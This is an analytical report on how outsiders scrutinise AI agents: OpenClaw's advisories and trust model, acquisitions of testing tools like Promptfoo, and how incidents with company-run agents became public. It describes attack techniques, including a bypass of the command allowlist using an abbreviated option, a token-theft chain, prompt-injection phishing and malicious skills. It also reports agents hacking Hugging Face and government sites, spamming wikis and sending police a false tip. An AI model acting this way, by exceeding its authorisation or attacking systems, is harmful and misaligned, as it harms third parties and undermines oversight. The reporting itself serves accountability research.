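OpenClaw's maintainers kept publishing such evidence after the deal. OpenClaw could let an agent run certain harmless commands without asking its user. One was "sort", which puts lines of text in order. The rules blocked its "--compress-program" option because it can start another program, but "sort" also accepts shortened options, so "--compress-prog" passed the check and had the same effect. The maintainers fixed this and two other ways around the same rules between 22 and 24 February. Outsiders can still read the faulty line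 and its replacement.

Public advisories also let the researchers combine three flaws into one attack. An attacker who could influence the agent's tool calls could make it connect to a hostile server and hand over its access token. The attacker could then log in with the token, add programs to the agent's list of approved commands, and run them with the user's full privileges. Each advisory covered one step, and none of the three had the highest severity rating.

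### Why the number rose in late February

OpenClaw's popularity attracted researchers. The project had about 200,000 stars on GitHub the day after the deal and 388,000 by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). But the number of reports didn't follow the number of users, or March and April would have had more than February. The rate of new attention fits the timing better, since the first 200,000 stars came within weeks and the next 188,000 took six months. However, it doesn't explain why publication peaked in the second half of February.

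The Texas study describes the first wave as a "coordinated 73-advisory audit". It also applies the phrase to a February snapshot of 190 advisories, which would include much of the second wave. The credits don't suggest coordination in either case. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort listed who had reported the 73 advisories public on 16 February. AISLE, the security firm he co-founded, had 15, the next five reporters had between four and nine each, and everyone else shared 31. (The total is slightly above 73 because some advisories credit more than one reporter.) A single audit would be unlikely to have so many independent reporters, and it couldn't explain why publication sped up after the first wave.

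AI-assisted bug hunting accounts for part of the volume. AISLE used an autonomous AI system to find its 15 flaws in about two weeks. AI also makes bad reports easy to write. Steinberger counted 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, about 12 a day, and the maintainers closed 746 of them as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 submitted as critical. Still, AI tools did not get worse in March, so they can't be the reason the rate fell.

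Changes in how the project handled reports probably explain the peak. Advisories are dated when they are published, so a backlog can look like a burst of discovery. Fort wrote on 16 February that AISLE had reported further flaws that the maintainers were still working on, and the second wave began before they had finished fixing the flaws from the first. The project then published only about three advisories a day in the first ten days of March. The Texas researchers attribute the third wave to a more mature disclosure process and a wider group of researchers.

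Probably, fame and AI tools filled the maintainers' inbox with reports in early February, and the maintainers cleared much of the backlog in the second half of the month. This could have happened without the deal. Steinberger says the number of incoming reports dropped significantly in the following months as the team hardened the system. Researchers may also have moved on to newer targets or been put off by the rejection rate. A drop in any count of public failures could mean that there are fewer flaws or that a smaller share of them is visible.

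### Why other trackers found far fewer

AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) showed five vulnerabilities on 15 February, and Fort counted 73 a day later. Both were right, because AKAOMA counts CVE records and Fort counted advisories on GitHub.

Maintainers can publish GitHub advisories on their own, but a CVE number has to come from an authorised body, which needs the details in a set format. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company authorised to issue the numbers, offered to process 170 OpenClaw advisories that had none. One maintainer didn't reply, and another answered that GitHub advisories were "fine at this stage". MITRE, which helps coordinate the CVE system, objected that the procedure applied to individual vulnerabilities, not to a whole project.

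The next day, *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), an automated record by the security engineer Jerry Gamblin, listed 81 CVEs, compared with the 255 advisories Gooding had found on the project's own page.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | AKAOMA | CVE records | 5 |
| 16 February | Fort | Published advisories | 73 |
| 10 March | Gooding | Published advisories | 255 |
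| 11 March | *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* | CVE records | 81 |
| 15 April | *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* | Advisories | 470 |
| 30 April | OpenClaw | Published advisories | 535 |
| 30 April | OpenClaw | All reports, including rejected ones | 1,309 |

A search for "openclaw" can also miss some early records because they list the product as Clawdbot. Some counts cover only the main software package, while others include the Windows app and ClawHub, the marketplace for skills.

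The CVE dates could mislead anyone studying the deal even more, because they mostly reflect when the paperwork was completed. Of the 81 CVE records in Gamblin's tracker, five date from before 15 February and 76 from after it, an apparent fifteenfold jump. However, 46 of the later records are dated 5 March, and at least 40 of those concern flaws repaired in version 2026.2.14 or earlier. Several are AISLE's findings, which Fort described as already patched on 16 February.

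Many companies scan their computers with software that recognises only CVE numbers, so a flaw listed only in a GitHub advisory may never appear in their results. GitHub's own alerts also miss flaws, because unreviewed advisories don't trigger automatic warnings. Gooding cites research that found GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of more than 288,000 advisories. So although OpenClaw was publishing a great deal about its flaws, many of the people who needed that information would not have seen it.

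VulnCheck continued to assign CVE numbers anyway. On 12 June, for example, it assigned one to a flaw that let attackers forge an identity (GCVE, *CVE-2026-53832*, 2026). *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* later listed 401 CVE records for the main package. Public attack code existed for 11 of them, and none was on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

### What never becomes an advisory

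Only 11 of the 470 advisories, or 2.3%, concern the agent's context window, the text the model reads before it acts. The share was 2.6% in the February snapshot, when the total was smaller. Prompt injection works through the context window, but OpenClaw's trust model counts it as a vulnerability only when it bypasses a security boundary. This rule is probably the main reason the share is so low.

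Suppose a user lets an agent read and send email. A stranger emails to ask for a password, and the agent finds one in the mailbox and sends it. The agent had permission to read and send email, so the framework worked as designed and, under the rules, the incident does not lead to an advisory.

Two other cases show which flaws are treated as vulnerabilities. OpenClaw used to copy the name of the current folder into the agent's standing instructions without checking it, so an attacker who controlled the folder name could add instructions. This flaw did get an advisory and a CVE number, because the framework lacked a specific check that the maintainers could add. The security company Snyk lists another flaw, which let a prompt-injected model change settings reserved for the operator, a restriction that OpenClaw was supposed to enforce.

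The rule is reasonable because an advisory tells users which version to install, and no version of OpenClaw can guarantee that a deceptive email will never mislead a model. Steinberger also designed the agent for one trusted person, so he regards many complaints about shared agents as misunderstandings. The rejected reports he cites, such as "plugins execute code", do sound worthless. But GitHub doesn't show closed private reports publicly, so outsiders can't check the other reports his team rejected or count how many described real misbehaviour.

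Outsiders have had to learn how OpenClaw behaves by running it themselves. In *Agents of Chaos*, a project that drew attention in February, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found what Steinberger concedes were "ugly failures". He objected that they had disabled the guardrails and the sandbox, then presented the results as normal use. The researchers later added a short acknowledgement. Both sides could argue from the same evidence because OpenClaw's default settings are public.

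Such tests continued after the deal. In August the newsletter tl;dr sec summarised an experiment by Itay Yashar of the security company Varonis, who gave an OpenClaw agent a mailbox full of invented passwords and customer records. He sent it four kinds of phishing message, testing the agent with one model from Google and one from OpenAI. The agent failed both tests that relied on a plausible request from a person. In one, it forwarded cloud keys, database passwords and login credentials to an outside address. Six months after Steinberger joined OpenAI, an outsider could still publish embarrassing results about his agent running on an OpenAI model. Four scenarios with invented data can't show how often such failures happen to real users.

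Malicious skills are also largely missing from the advisories. The Texas study describes one that claimed to fetch stock prices. Following the skill's instructions, the agent told the user to first install a helper program, which was malware. The user ran the program, so it never went through OpenClaw's command checks. Someone reported the skill as an ordinary issue in the repository. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported more cases in June, including two that stole data from Macs.

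In the month before Steinberger's post, ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation issues. About 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills an automatic filter had wrongly flagged. Steinberger promised to publish more of ClawHub's security findings soon. Those findings would help show how often skills make agents do harm, which a list of framework flaws can't show.

Advisories also don't cover how people set up their agents. Fort cites researchers who found more than 42,000 OpenClaw installations open to the internet and judged 93% of them vulnerable because of default settings. Any of the vulnerable installations could have been running a fully patched version.

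### Who examines the code now

Some of the people who find OpenClaw's flaws have joined the project. Fort's list credits nine of the first 73 advisories to a GitHub user called vincentkoc, second only to AISLE. In July the foundation introduced Vincent Koc, presumably the same person, as its chief architect. Even before the deal, the project had taken on as an adviser Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who had demonstrated weaknesses in it.

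Hiring critics is sensible and probably makes the agent safer. It also changes what the public learns, because an employee who finds a flaw can fix it without publishing anything. Tencent's internal security team exchanges vulnerability information directly with the project. OpenAI's Codex Security, CodeQL and other automatic tools catch weak code before it enters the repository, so some flaws that would have become advisories in February are now fixed before release. Fewer reports in Steinberger's figures could therefore mean either that flaws are being caught earlier or that outsiders have lost interest.

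The maintainers still published advisories for later versions. NixOS, a Linux project that tracks vulnerabilities in the software it distributes, lists one for a flaw in versions before 2026.6.5 that let less trusted callers run commands they lacked permission to run.

Outsiders could also see which criticisms the project left unanswered. Eykholt and colleagues had found that in February OpenClaw's main session ran outside any sandbox by default. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to security, memory and collaboration in version 2.0, which appeared at the end of August. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register, the release included a new sandbox for untrusted code but left it switched off, and stored users' secrets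 without encryption.

Version 2.0 also lets several people share one agent in a cloud session, which fits awkwardly with a trust model built around one trusted person per agent. In the spring Steinberger advised groups to set up a separate agent for each set of people who trust one another. If sharing becomes common, the project will have to decide whether one participant misusing another's access counts as a vulnerability or as expected behaviour, and that decision will affect the number of advisories as much as the code does.

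The project continued to document its releases publicly in the autumn. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, from October, added full backups. These could also help outside investigators, who would have a better chance of working out what went wrong in an incident if they had a copy of the agent's state from before it.

### An audit under OpenAI's programme

In September 2026, OpenClaw published a recap of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of that recap, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to help search the code, and the firm's experts reviewed the results. The project included the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support version 2026.7.33.

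Several of the flaws came from the way agents work through long tasks. Permissions did not always carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next, and the framework sometimes checked one file or action and then used a different one. A scanner that looks for known bad patterns could easily miss such flaws, because each step may look correct on its own. The auditors also concluded that an agent's permissions need rechecking while it works, so that the agent loses access as soon as its owner withdraws it.

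The audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which security engineers look for flaws in open-source software and help fix them. OpenAI states that each engagement begins in consultation with the project's maintainer. On Trail of Bits' site, a maintainer of one participating project describes a first conversation about earlier reviews and neglected parts of the code. OpenClaw's maintainers therefore probably helped choose the audit's scope. Their leader is an OpenAI employee, so OpenAI may have had influence both as the programme's organiser and through the project being audited.

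It is less clear who paid for the audit. OpenAI says Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the programme's first phase, and the firm calls the arrangement a partnership. Either OpenAI paid the firm or the firm contributed its engineers' time. Either way, the foundation seems to have received an audit that few volunteer projects could afford, and the auditors had a business relationship with OpenAI.

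This arrangement doesn't make the findings unreliable, because Trail of Bits' engineers don't work for the foundation and a security firm with a record of overlooking flaws would soon lose customers. The arrangement gives more reason to worry about what the auditors weren't asked to examine, such as how OpenClaw handles data sent to OpenAI's models.

The audit increased scrutiny of OpenClaw, but it might have happened without the deal. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, and a project as widely used as OpenClaw would have been an obvious candidate. Steinberger's job may have made the audit quicker or easier to arrange. AISLE had already examined the code in February on its own initiative, and others can still do so with non-OpenAI tools.

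Outsiders can learn from the recap how many flaws the auditors found, how serious they were and which versions fix them. The findings went into 27 advisories that ClawBeat describes as private, which on GitHub means that only maintainers and people they invite can read them. Projects normally keep advisories private until users have updated. If these stay private, an outsider who wants to check one of the two serious fixes will have to work out which code change it was, as Hoger did with MySQL, though OpenClaw's full history of changes is public.

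## Acquisitions of tools that test, monitor and run agents

The Trail of Bits auditors used OpenAI's Codex to help search OpenClaw's code, so a company with a stake in the project had also built one of the tools for examining it. Most outsiders rely at least partly on testing tools that other people maintain, and in 2026 AI and security companies bought several of the firms that maintain them.

If a testing tool gets worse, outsiders find fewer faults in every agent they test with it, whereas a buyer who closes one agent's code limits scrutiny of only that agent. Suppose researchers use one tool to test 200 agents with 50 faults each, and it finds 40% of the faults, or 4,000. If the tool falls behind and finds only 36%, they miss another 400, as many as they would miss if 20 of the agents became impossible to test.

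Many users of these tools are companies testing their own agents before release. This testing prevents failures, but it isn't outside scrutiny. Acquiring a popular tool therefore affects outside scrutiny less than one would expect from its number of users.

### Four questions about independence

People who call a testing tool "neutral" or "independent" may have any of four questions in mind:

- Who owns the tool? An owner that also sells agents may gain from tests that flatter its own products.
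- Who decides what it tests? Somebody has to choose the attacks, the models the tool can connect to, and the rule for counting an attack as successful.
- Who sees the results? They may stay on the tester's computer, or the tool's owner may hold a copy.
- Who may publish them? A contract can forbid customers to share what they find.

An acquisition may change only who owns a tool. Researchers who run an open-source tool can still change the attacks, keep the results and publish them, even if the tool belongs to the company whose agent they are testing. By contrast, someone who pays an independent testing service may receive only a summary and need permission to share it.

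Testers from an independent organisation may also have to accept conditions on publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a programme in which outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The programme's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and the timing of publication. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's announcement that it was buying a testing tool contained no comparable terms.

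### What OpenAI bought with Promptfoo

That tool was Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing AI applications, including agents. Ian Webster, then a team leader at the chat service Discord, started it in his spare time because ordinary security scanners could not deal with prompt injection. He and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024.

The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* explains how Promptfoo works. A tester connects it to an application's chat window or programming interface, and AI models send the application messages, posing as users or attackers. If an attack succeeds, Promptfoo records it, analyses why it worked and uses the result to write harder attacks. Another model, the grader, can judge whether a response counts as a failure.

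Many of the faults it tests for are behavioural, and access to source code helps least in finding faults of that kind. For example, a customer-service agent might reveal the contents of a database, or a homework tutor might start giving political opinions.

Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, reported that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo and that 130,000 used it each month, including teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. The Next Web gave much lower figures, 125,000 developers and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies, but these date from July 2025, and the 30 companies used the paid enterprise platform. Promptfoo also listed teams at Anthropic and Google, two of OpenAI's competitors, among its users.

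OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March, and a notice in Promptfoo's repository gives 16 March as the date the company moved to OpenAI. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for agents that work inside businesses, and to continue the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would keep supporting a diverse range of models and providers. Neither announcement specified how long these promises would last or gave anyone outside OpenAI a way to enforce them.

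### Promptfoo's repository since the deal

The promise about the licence has held so far. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) still listed Promptfoo under the permissive MIT licence on 9 November, with a release from 25 October. The open-source edition was free for up to 10,000 probes (individual test attacks) a month.

Other measures are less clear. The figures below come mainly from Snyk's *promptfoo vulnerabilities*, which dates each release, and from ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects.

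| Measure | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | MIT |
| Releases | 7 in the 34 days from 3 February 2026, or 1.4 a week | 12 from 9 March to the end of May, or 1 a week |
| Downloads a month | About 208,000 in spring 2025, 353,000 in autumn 2025 | About 416,000 in spring 2026 |
| People who had ever contributed code | More than 248 in March 2026 | 298 in June 2026 |
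| Rival models | Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and others | Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and others |

Promptfoo's releases became less frequent, but this began before the deal. *github promptfoo/promptfoo 0.120.12* (2026) dates version 0.120.12 to 12 January, and version 0.120.21 followed on 3 February, a pace of nearly three releases a week. Fewer releases also don't necessarily mean less development, because a project can put more changes into each one. Downloads kept growing, though more slowly than in 2025, but the count includes automatic installations by companies' build systems.

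The contributor counts probably use different methods, so the rise from 248 to 298 may not mean that 50 new people arrived in three months. Counts of pull requests are even less reliable. For the year to June 2026, ecosyste.ms lists 984 pull requests and 89 issues. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues together in one sequence, and Promptfoo's numbers rose from about 6,340 in late November to 8,193 in mid-March, more than 1,800 in under four months. Ecosyste.ms must have missed much of the activity, so its figures can't show whether outsiders proposed fewer changes after the deal.

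Promptfoo had a large community of users, but a small team wrote most of its code, and that team joined OpenAI. The founders' two accounts made 5,482 of the project's 8,907 commits. Seven automated accounts made about 1,540, so the founders made nearly three-quarters of the commits that came from people. The 268 least active accounts together made 458 commits, or 5% of the total.

Before the deal, Promptfoo was quick to add models from OpenAI's rivals. *github promptfoo/promptfoo promptfoo-v0.119.12* (2025) added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic released it. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* also list new Gemini, Grok and Llama models added in the preceding months. After the deal, the repository's front page still offered comparisons of OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and with models on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

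OpenAI has not removed support for competitors' models from Promptfoo. If it neglected that support, the first sign would be a delay between a rival model's release and Promptfoo's support for it. Anyone can measure that delay from the public release history, though doing so now takes slightly more work because in July the page of monthly summaries still ended with January 2026.

Even with a long delay, people could still test a rival's product, because Promptfoo can send its attacks to any web address that accepts requests, and users can write their own connections. Leaving a competitor off the built-in list would make testing its product somewhat less convenient.

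OpenAI has also made Promptfoo the successor to its own hosted Evals platform, which kept tests and results in OpenAI's dashboard. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* shows that this platform, too, could test other companies' models. OpenAI made Evals read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled it to close on 30 November. Its migration guide directs users to Promptfoo, where they can keep tests with their own code and run them on their own machines. Users who switch gain more control over who sees their results, but they have one OpenAI-owned testing tool instead of two.

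### Five other products

Between June and November 2026, OpenAI, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike bought or agreed to buy five other products that test, monitor or run agents. Most were closed or commercial before the deals, so the deals could do little to reduce outsiders' access to source code.

| Product | What it does | Licence before the deal | Buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
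| Fiddler | Records and evaluates agents' decisions | Commercial | CrowdStrike | Becomes part of CrowdStrike's Falcon platform |
| Dreadnode | Attacks models and agents before release | Commercial | CrowdStrike | Joins CrowdStrike's products |
| Conductor | Runs several coding agents at once | Closed app and cloud service | Meta | Cloud service closed; app gets updates until early 2027 |
| Ona | Runs agents in cloud environments | Commercial; its older Gitpod platform had open code | OpenAI | Joined the Codex team |
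| Pierre | Stores code and displays changes to it | Open-source libraries; commercial storage service | OpenAI | Libraries to stay open; storage features to move into Codex |

Fiddler and Dreadnode are the closest to Promptfoo in purpose. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, explains that they are meant to address cases where an agent has valid credentials and uses only approved tools, yet ignores its instructions or claims to have finished work it never did. Fiddler traces an agent's decisions and produces records for audits. Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attacks and ranks the problems it finds. The Wall Street Journal put the prices at $400 million and $95 million, and CrowdStrike expects both deals to close in the quarter ending in January 2027.

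The customer sees the results of both products and can keep them private. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises Fiddler as a way for enterprises to see what every agent did and prove that it stayed within its task. Eykholt and colleagues found that companies had not always logged what their own agents did, and better records would help with that. An outside auditor would benefit only if the customer shared the records. That was also true before CrowdStrike made its offer, so the change of owner does little to increase or reduce outside scrutiny.

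CrowdStrike's conflict of interest also differs from OpenAI's. The company sells protection from dangerous agents, so it gains when customers worry about agents and has more reason to exaggerate faults than to hide them. But it also gains when customers run more agents. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, argued that companies will use more agents if they are certain they can stop them.

Conductor closed its cloud service on 20 November, 16 days after Meta's purchase of the company was announced. It had stopped accepting new sign-ups on 4 November and made the service read-only on 13 November. Dina reported that Conductor would begin deleting users' data after the closure. Although Conductor wasn't a testing tool, it let users compare how rival agents handled similar work by running agents from Anthropic and OpenAI side by side, each in its own copy of a project. Users who missed the export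 deadline may have lost evidence of how those agents behaved. They can still make such comparisons in the desktop app, which will get new models and critical fixes until early 2027.

OpenAI's acquisition of Ona, which provides cloud environments for agents to work in, closed on 10 August. Landgraf's *Ona is joining OpenAI* describes these environments as under the customer's control, with limited credentials for each agent and a record of what it did. OpenAI now supplies both the agent, Codex, and software that records the agent's actions. A customer whose environment runs in its own cloud can still hold the records. But if OpenAI changes what the software logs, a kind of event could go unrecorded for every customer at once. Nian and colleagues showed how one missing field can make a rule impossible to check.

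Pierre Computer Company makes tools for a similar purpose. A person usually checks a coding agent's edits by reading the changed lines. Pierre's Diffs library displays those changes, and its Trees library displays the project's files. OpenAI already used both in the Codex app when it announced on 4 November that it would acquire Pierre. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026), the libraries will remain open source and OpenAI will contribute to them. Customers can keep using Code Storage, Pierre's hosted service, while OpenAI brings its features into Codex, but OpenAI did not say when that arrangement will end. The deal still needed regulatory approval when it was announced.

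### The worry about conflicts of interest

AI Founders' *Your Agent-Ops Vendor Is Now Someone Else's Feature* (2026) argues against these deals in general, on the grounds that a tool that monitors or tests agents is most valuable when its owner sells no agents. Customers can then trust it to treat every product alike. Once a larger company owns the tool, its development follows that company's strategy. The post also quotes the consultant Pareekh Jain, who called the Conductor purchase "a small step, not a game-changer", and acknowledges that plenty of independent vendors remain.

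A biased owner could skew results without falsifying them, by leaving out an attack that works well on its own agents or letting support for competitors fall behind. Readers of an open repository can list the attacks it contains, but they wouldn't easily notice a missing one. The owner could also train its agents to resist the tool's attacks, so that they pass the tests without becoming much safer in general. Any developer, including OpenAI's rivals, can do that with public attacks. OpenAI's advantage would come from the attacks Promptfoo reserves for paying customers, if those come to include its best ones.

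In a newsletter about the deal, TinyFish raised the problem that the default grader for Promptfoo's red-team tests ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI had announced no separation between the people who run the open project and those who build its enterprise platform. If the grader tends to miss a certain kind of failure, every agent with that weakness scores too high. It might also grade agents built on related models more leniently.

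Promptfoo already used an OpenAI grader before OpenAI bought it, but the purchase put the testing tool, the default grader and some of the agents under test under one owner. An outsider can check for favouritism by saving the agents' responses and having another company's model grade them too. It would be a warning sign if the OpenAI grader were more lenient than the other grader only towards agents that run on OpenAI models. A person would still need to read the disputed responses, since the second grader might be the unfair one. The risk of favouritism is real because of OpenAI's incentives, but nobody has shown that Promptfoo's scores favour OpenAI.

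### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of these acquisitions can first argue that Promptfoo's open licence lets researchers keep running the existing code and publishing their findings. The evidence since March supports this argument for Promptfoo, and Pierre's libraries should have the same protection. The argument doesn't apply to Fiddler, Dreadnode or Conductor, because their customers had no open version to keep using.

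The licence does more to keep Promptfoo's existing attacks available than to ensure that new ones are added. In November 2025, Promptfoo added models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and introduced a new attack method that works over several messages. A copy no longer updated after that month would still run, but it would miss newer weaknesses. TinyFish argued that forking the code would be easier than recreating its community of 248 contributors. The commit record suggests that the 23-person company would be harder to replace than the community, since its staff did most of the work.

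Another reply is that other tools remain available. Agent Security Index lists ten open-source tools and six commercial ones. They include Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models and agents. Inspect has an MIT licence and had a new release on 7 November. ETH Zurich, a university, maintains AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues tested their method, and neither the university nor the institute sells agents.

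Several of the other surviving tools belong to large technology companies. NVIDIA develops the scanner garak, Microsoft owns PyRIT, and Tencent owns A.I.G, which also scans agents' skills. Of the six commercial tools, SPLX belongs to the security company Zscaler, Enkrypt AI belongs to the software company Anaconda, and Dreadnode is being acquired by CrowdStrike. Buyers who want a tool whose owner has no other product to promote therefore have fairly few options.

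But outsiders need only one good tool whose owner has no interest in the agent under test. NVIDIA's garak is useful for checking an OpenAI model, and Promptfoo for checking one of Microsoft's. Developers already combine products from different companies. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), for example, recommends NVIDIA's scanner to Red Hat's customers. If garak found a serious weakness that Promptfoo kept missing in OpenAI's agents, people would notice. This is the best supported of the replies, as long as the tools test enough of the same things to be compared. Their coverage differs, because a scanner built to probe a model with single prompts may not test what an agent does with its tools over a long task.

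The last reply is that more people will test their agents once testing comes with the platform. This is plausible, because a company is more likely to use a test that is already there than to find and install one. OpenAI plans to make automated attack tests a standard part of Frontier, whose early customers include Uber, State Farm and Intuit, but it hasn't published how many customers run the tests or what they find. Promptfoo's own downloads rose by about 18% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, compared with 70% over roughly the previous half-year, so there is no sign that the purchase sped up its spread.

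Even if testing spreads, most of it will be internal. In its announcement, OpenAI offers customers reports for their own oversight and compliance but doesn't mention publishing any results. A bank that finds a dangerous fault in its Frontier agent could fix it before anyone is harmed, and outsiders using the same model in their own agents might never hear about the fault.

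## How failures of company-run agents become public

When a company runs an agent on its own servers, outsiders usually can't read its code or its logs. They learn of a failure if the company discloses it, if researchers find traces of it elsewhere, or if an affected organisation notices and reports it. Governments and journalists sometimes publish what the others would have kept private. If most failures become public in these ways, such reports could replace the scrutiny lost when a buyer makes an agent closed-source, and the third premise would be wrong.

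In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other people's websites in ways their developers had not intended, and for several cases there is now a public record of who found out and when. These cases are only a partial test of whether acquisitions reduce outside scrutiny, because most of the agents were still being trained or tested, not used by customers, and none came from an acquired open-source project. They are still relevant because outsiders had no more access to these agents than to a closed product.

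The table lists six cases. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uncovered two of them. The delay is the time between the end of an event and its publication.

| Case | Date in 2026 | Known detection | Made public | Delay | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, Hugging Face | 16 July | 3 days | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents post thousands of messages on a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | By 4 September, outside researchers | 4 September | 74 days | Outside researchers |
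| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, OpenAI | 23 September | 96 days | Australia's prime minister |
| Agents try to hack three public data providers | 25 May–21 June | September, Transluce | 23 September | 94–120 days | Transluce |
| Agents try to hack a US Education Department site | 17 June | By 25 September, Transluce | 30 September | 105 days | Transluce |
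| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September, Anthropic | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic and the police, on the same day |

The public heard within days only when the victim itself noticed and stopped the intrusion. The other cases took two to four months to become public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI didn't yet know that the agent was its own. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an unrelated alert led OpenAI staff to examine one of their own cybersecurity tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced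 two of those credentials. OpenAI made its findings public on 21 July.

Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI waited five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its role. By OpenAI's own dates, it was unaware of the connection for four of those days, so most of the delay came from poor detection, and it disclosed its role quickly once it knew. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

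OpenAI had missed earlier warnings too. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the test, and they decided not to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and two days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders could learn of these events only from the company, which published them after the break-in forced an investigation.

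Outsiders wanted more detail than OpenAI's first announcement gave. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asking the company for "far more details". In an update to its statement on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI had promised further findings from the start, so the pressure may not have changed what it published.

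OpenAI's technical report names Modal, a cloud company, but refers to another affected firm only as "Organization 1". Modal told Axios that the agents had used a service one of its customers had left exposed, and that its own platform was not compromised (*Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark*, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, says the public still doesn't know whether the board's safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

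### What researchers found in public records

DSEwiki, a German wiki belonging to software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

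The researchers also released their data. Within hours the programmer Simon Willison had turned it into a public, searchable database, and he noted signs that the agents had used other wikis. Five days after the report, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters wrote that six groups of investigators had found the agents' messages on more than ten other sites, and that OpenAI had kept the activity quiet for months. Their story, carried by The Express Tribune (2026), quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who had counted 18 such sites and was almost certain there were more. Reuters called the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking.

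After the wiki report, Transluce searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security problems. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, going back to November 2025, although the researchers are confident only about activity from 6 March 2026 onwards. The agents were mostly looking up statistics. Three times, after ordinary requests failed, they tried to hack the organisation that held the data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

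Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts to OpenAI's agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched those of the wiki agents, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. They found no sign that any attempt succeeded, but they couldn't rule it out because the agents may also have used private scans or other services.

A week later they added US and Canadian government sites, this time also using a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude hacking attempts that failed, and no case in which agents obtained non-public information. The researchers were less sure whose agents these were, and did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The Education Department's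 site had received more than 200,000 requests in the June incident, but it was Transluce that told the department about it, on 25 September.

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, also began investigating after reading about the Australian and American cases. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that within days the company had identified 55 websites from which agents had taken data, most of it public.

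These investigators relied on public records that other organisations happened to keep, and they knew what to look for from an earlier case. They had no source code, logs or permission from OpenAI. Each report prompted the next, so the cluster of reports in September is weak evidence of how agents behaved that month. The hacking attempts they described happened in May and June.

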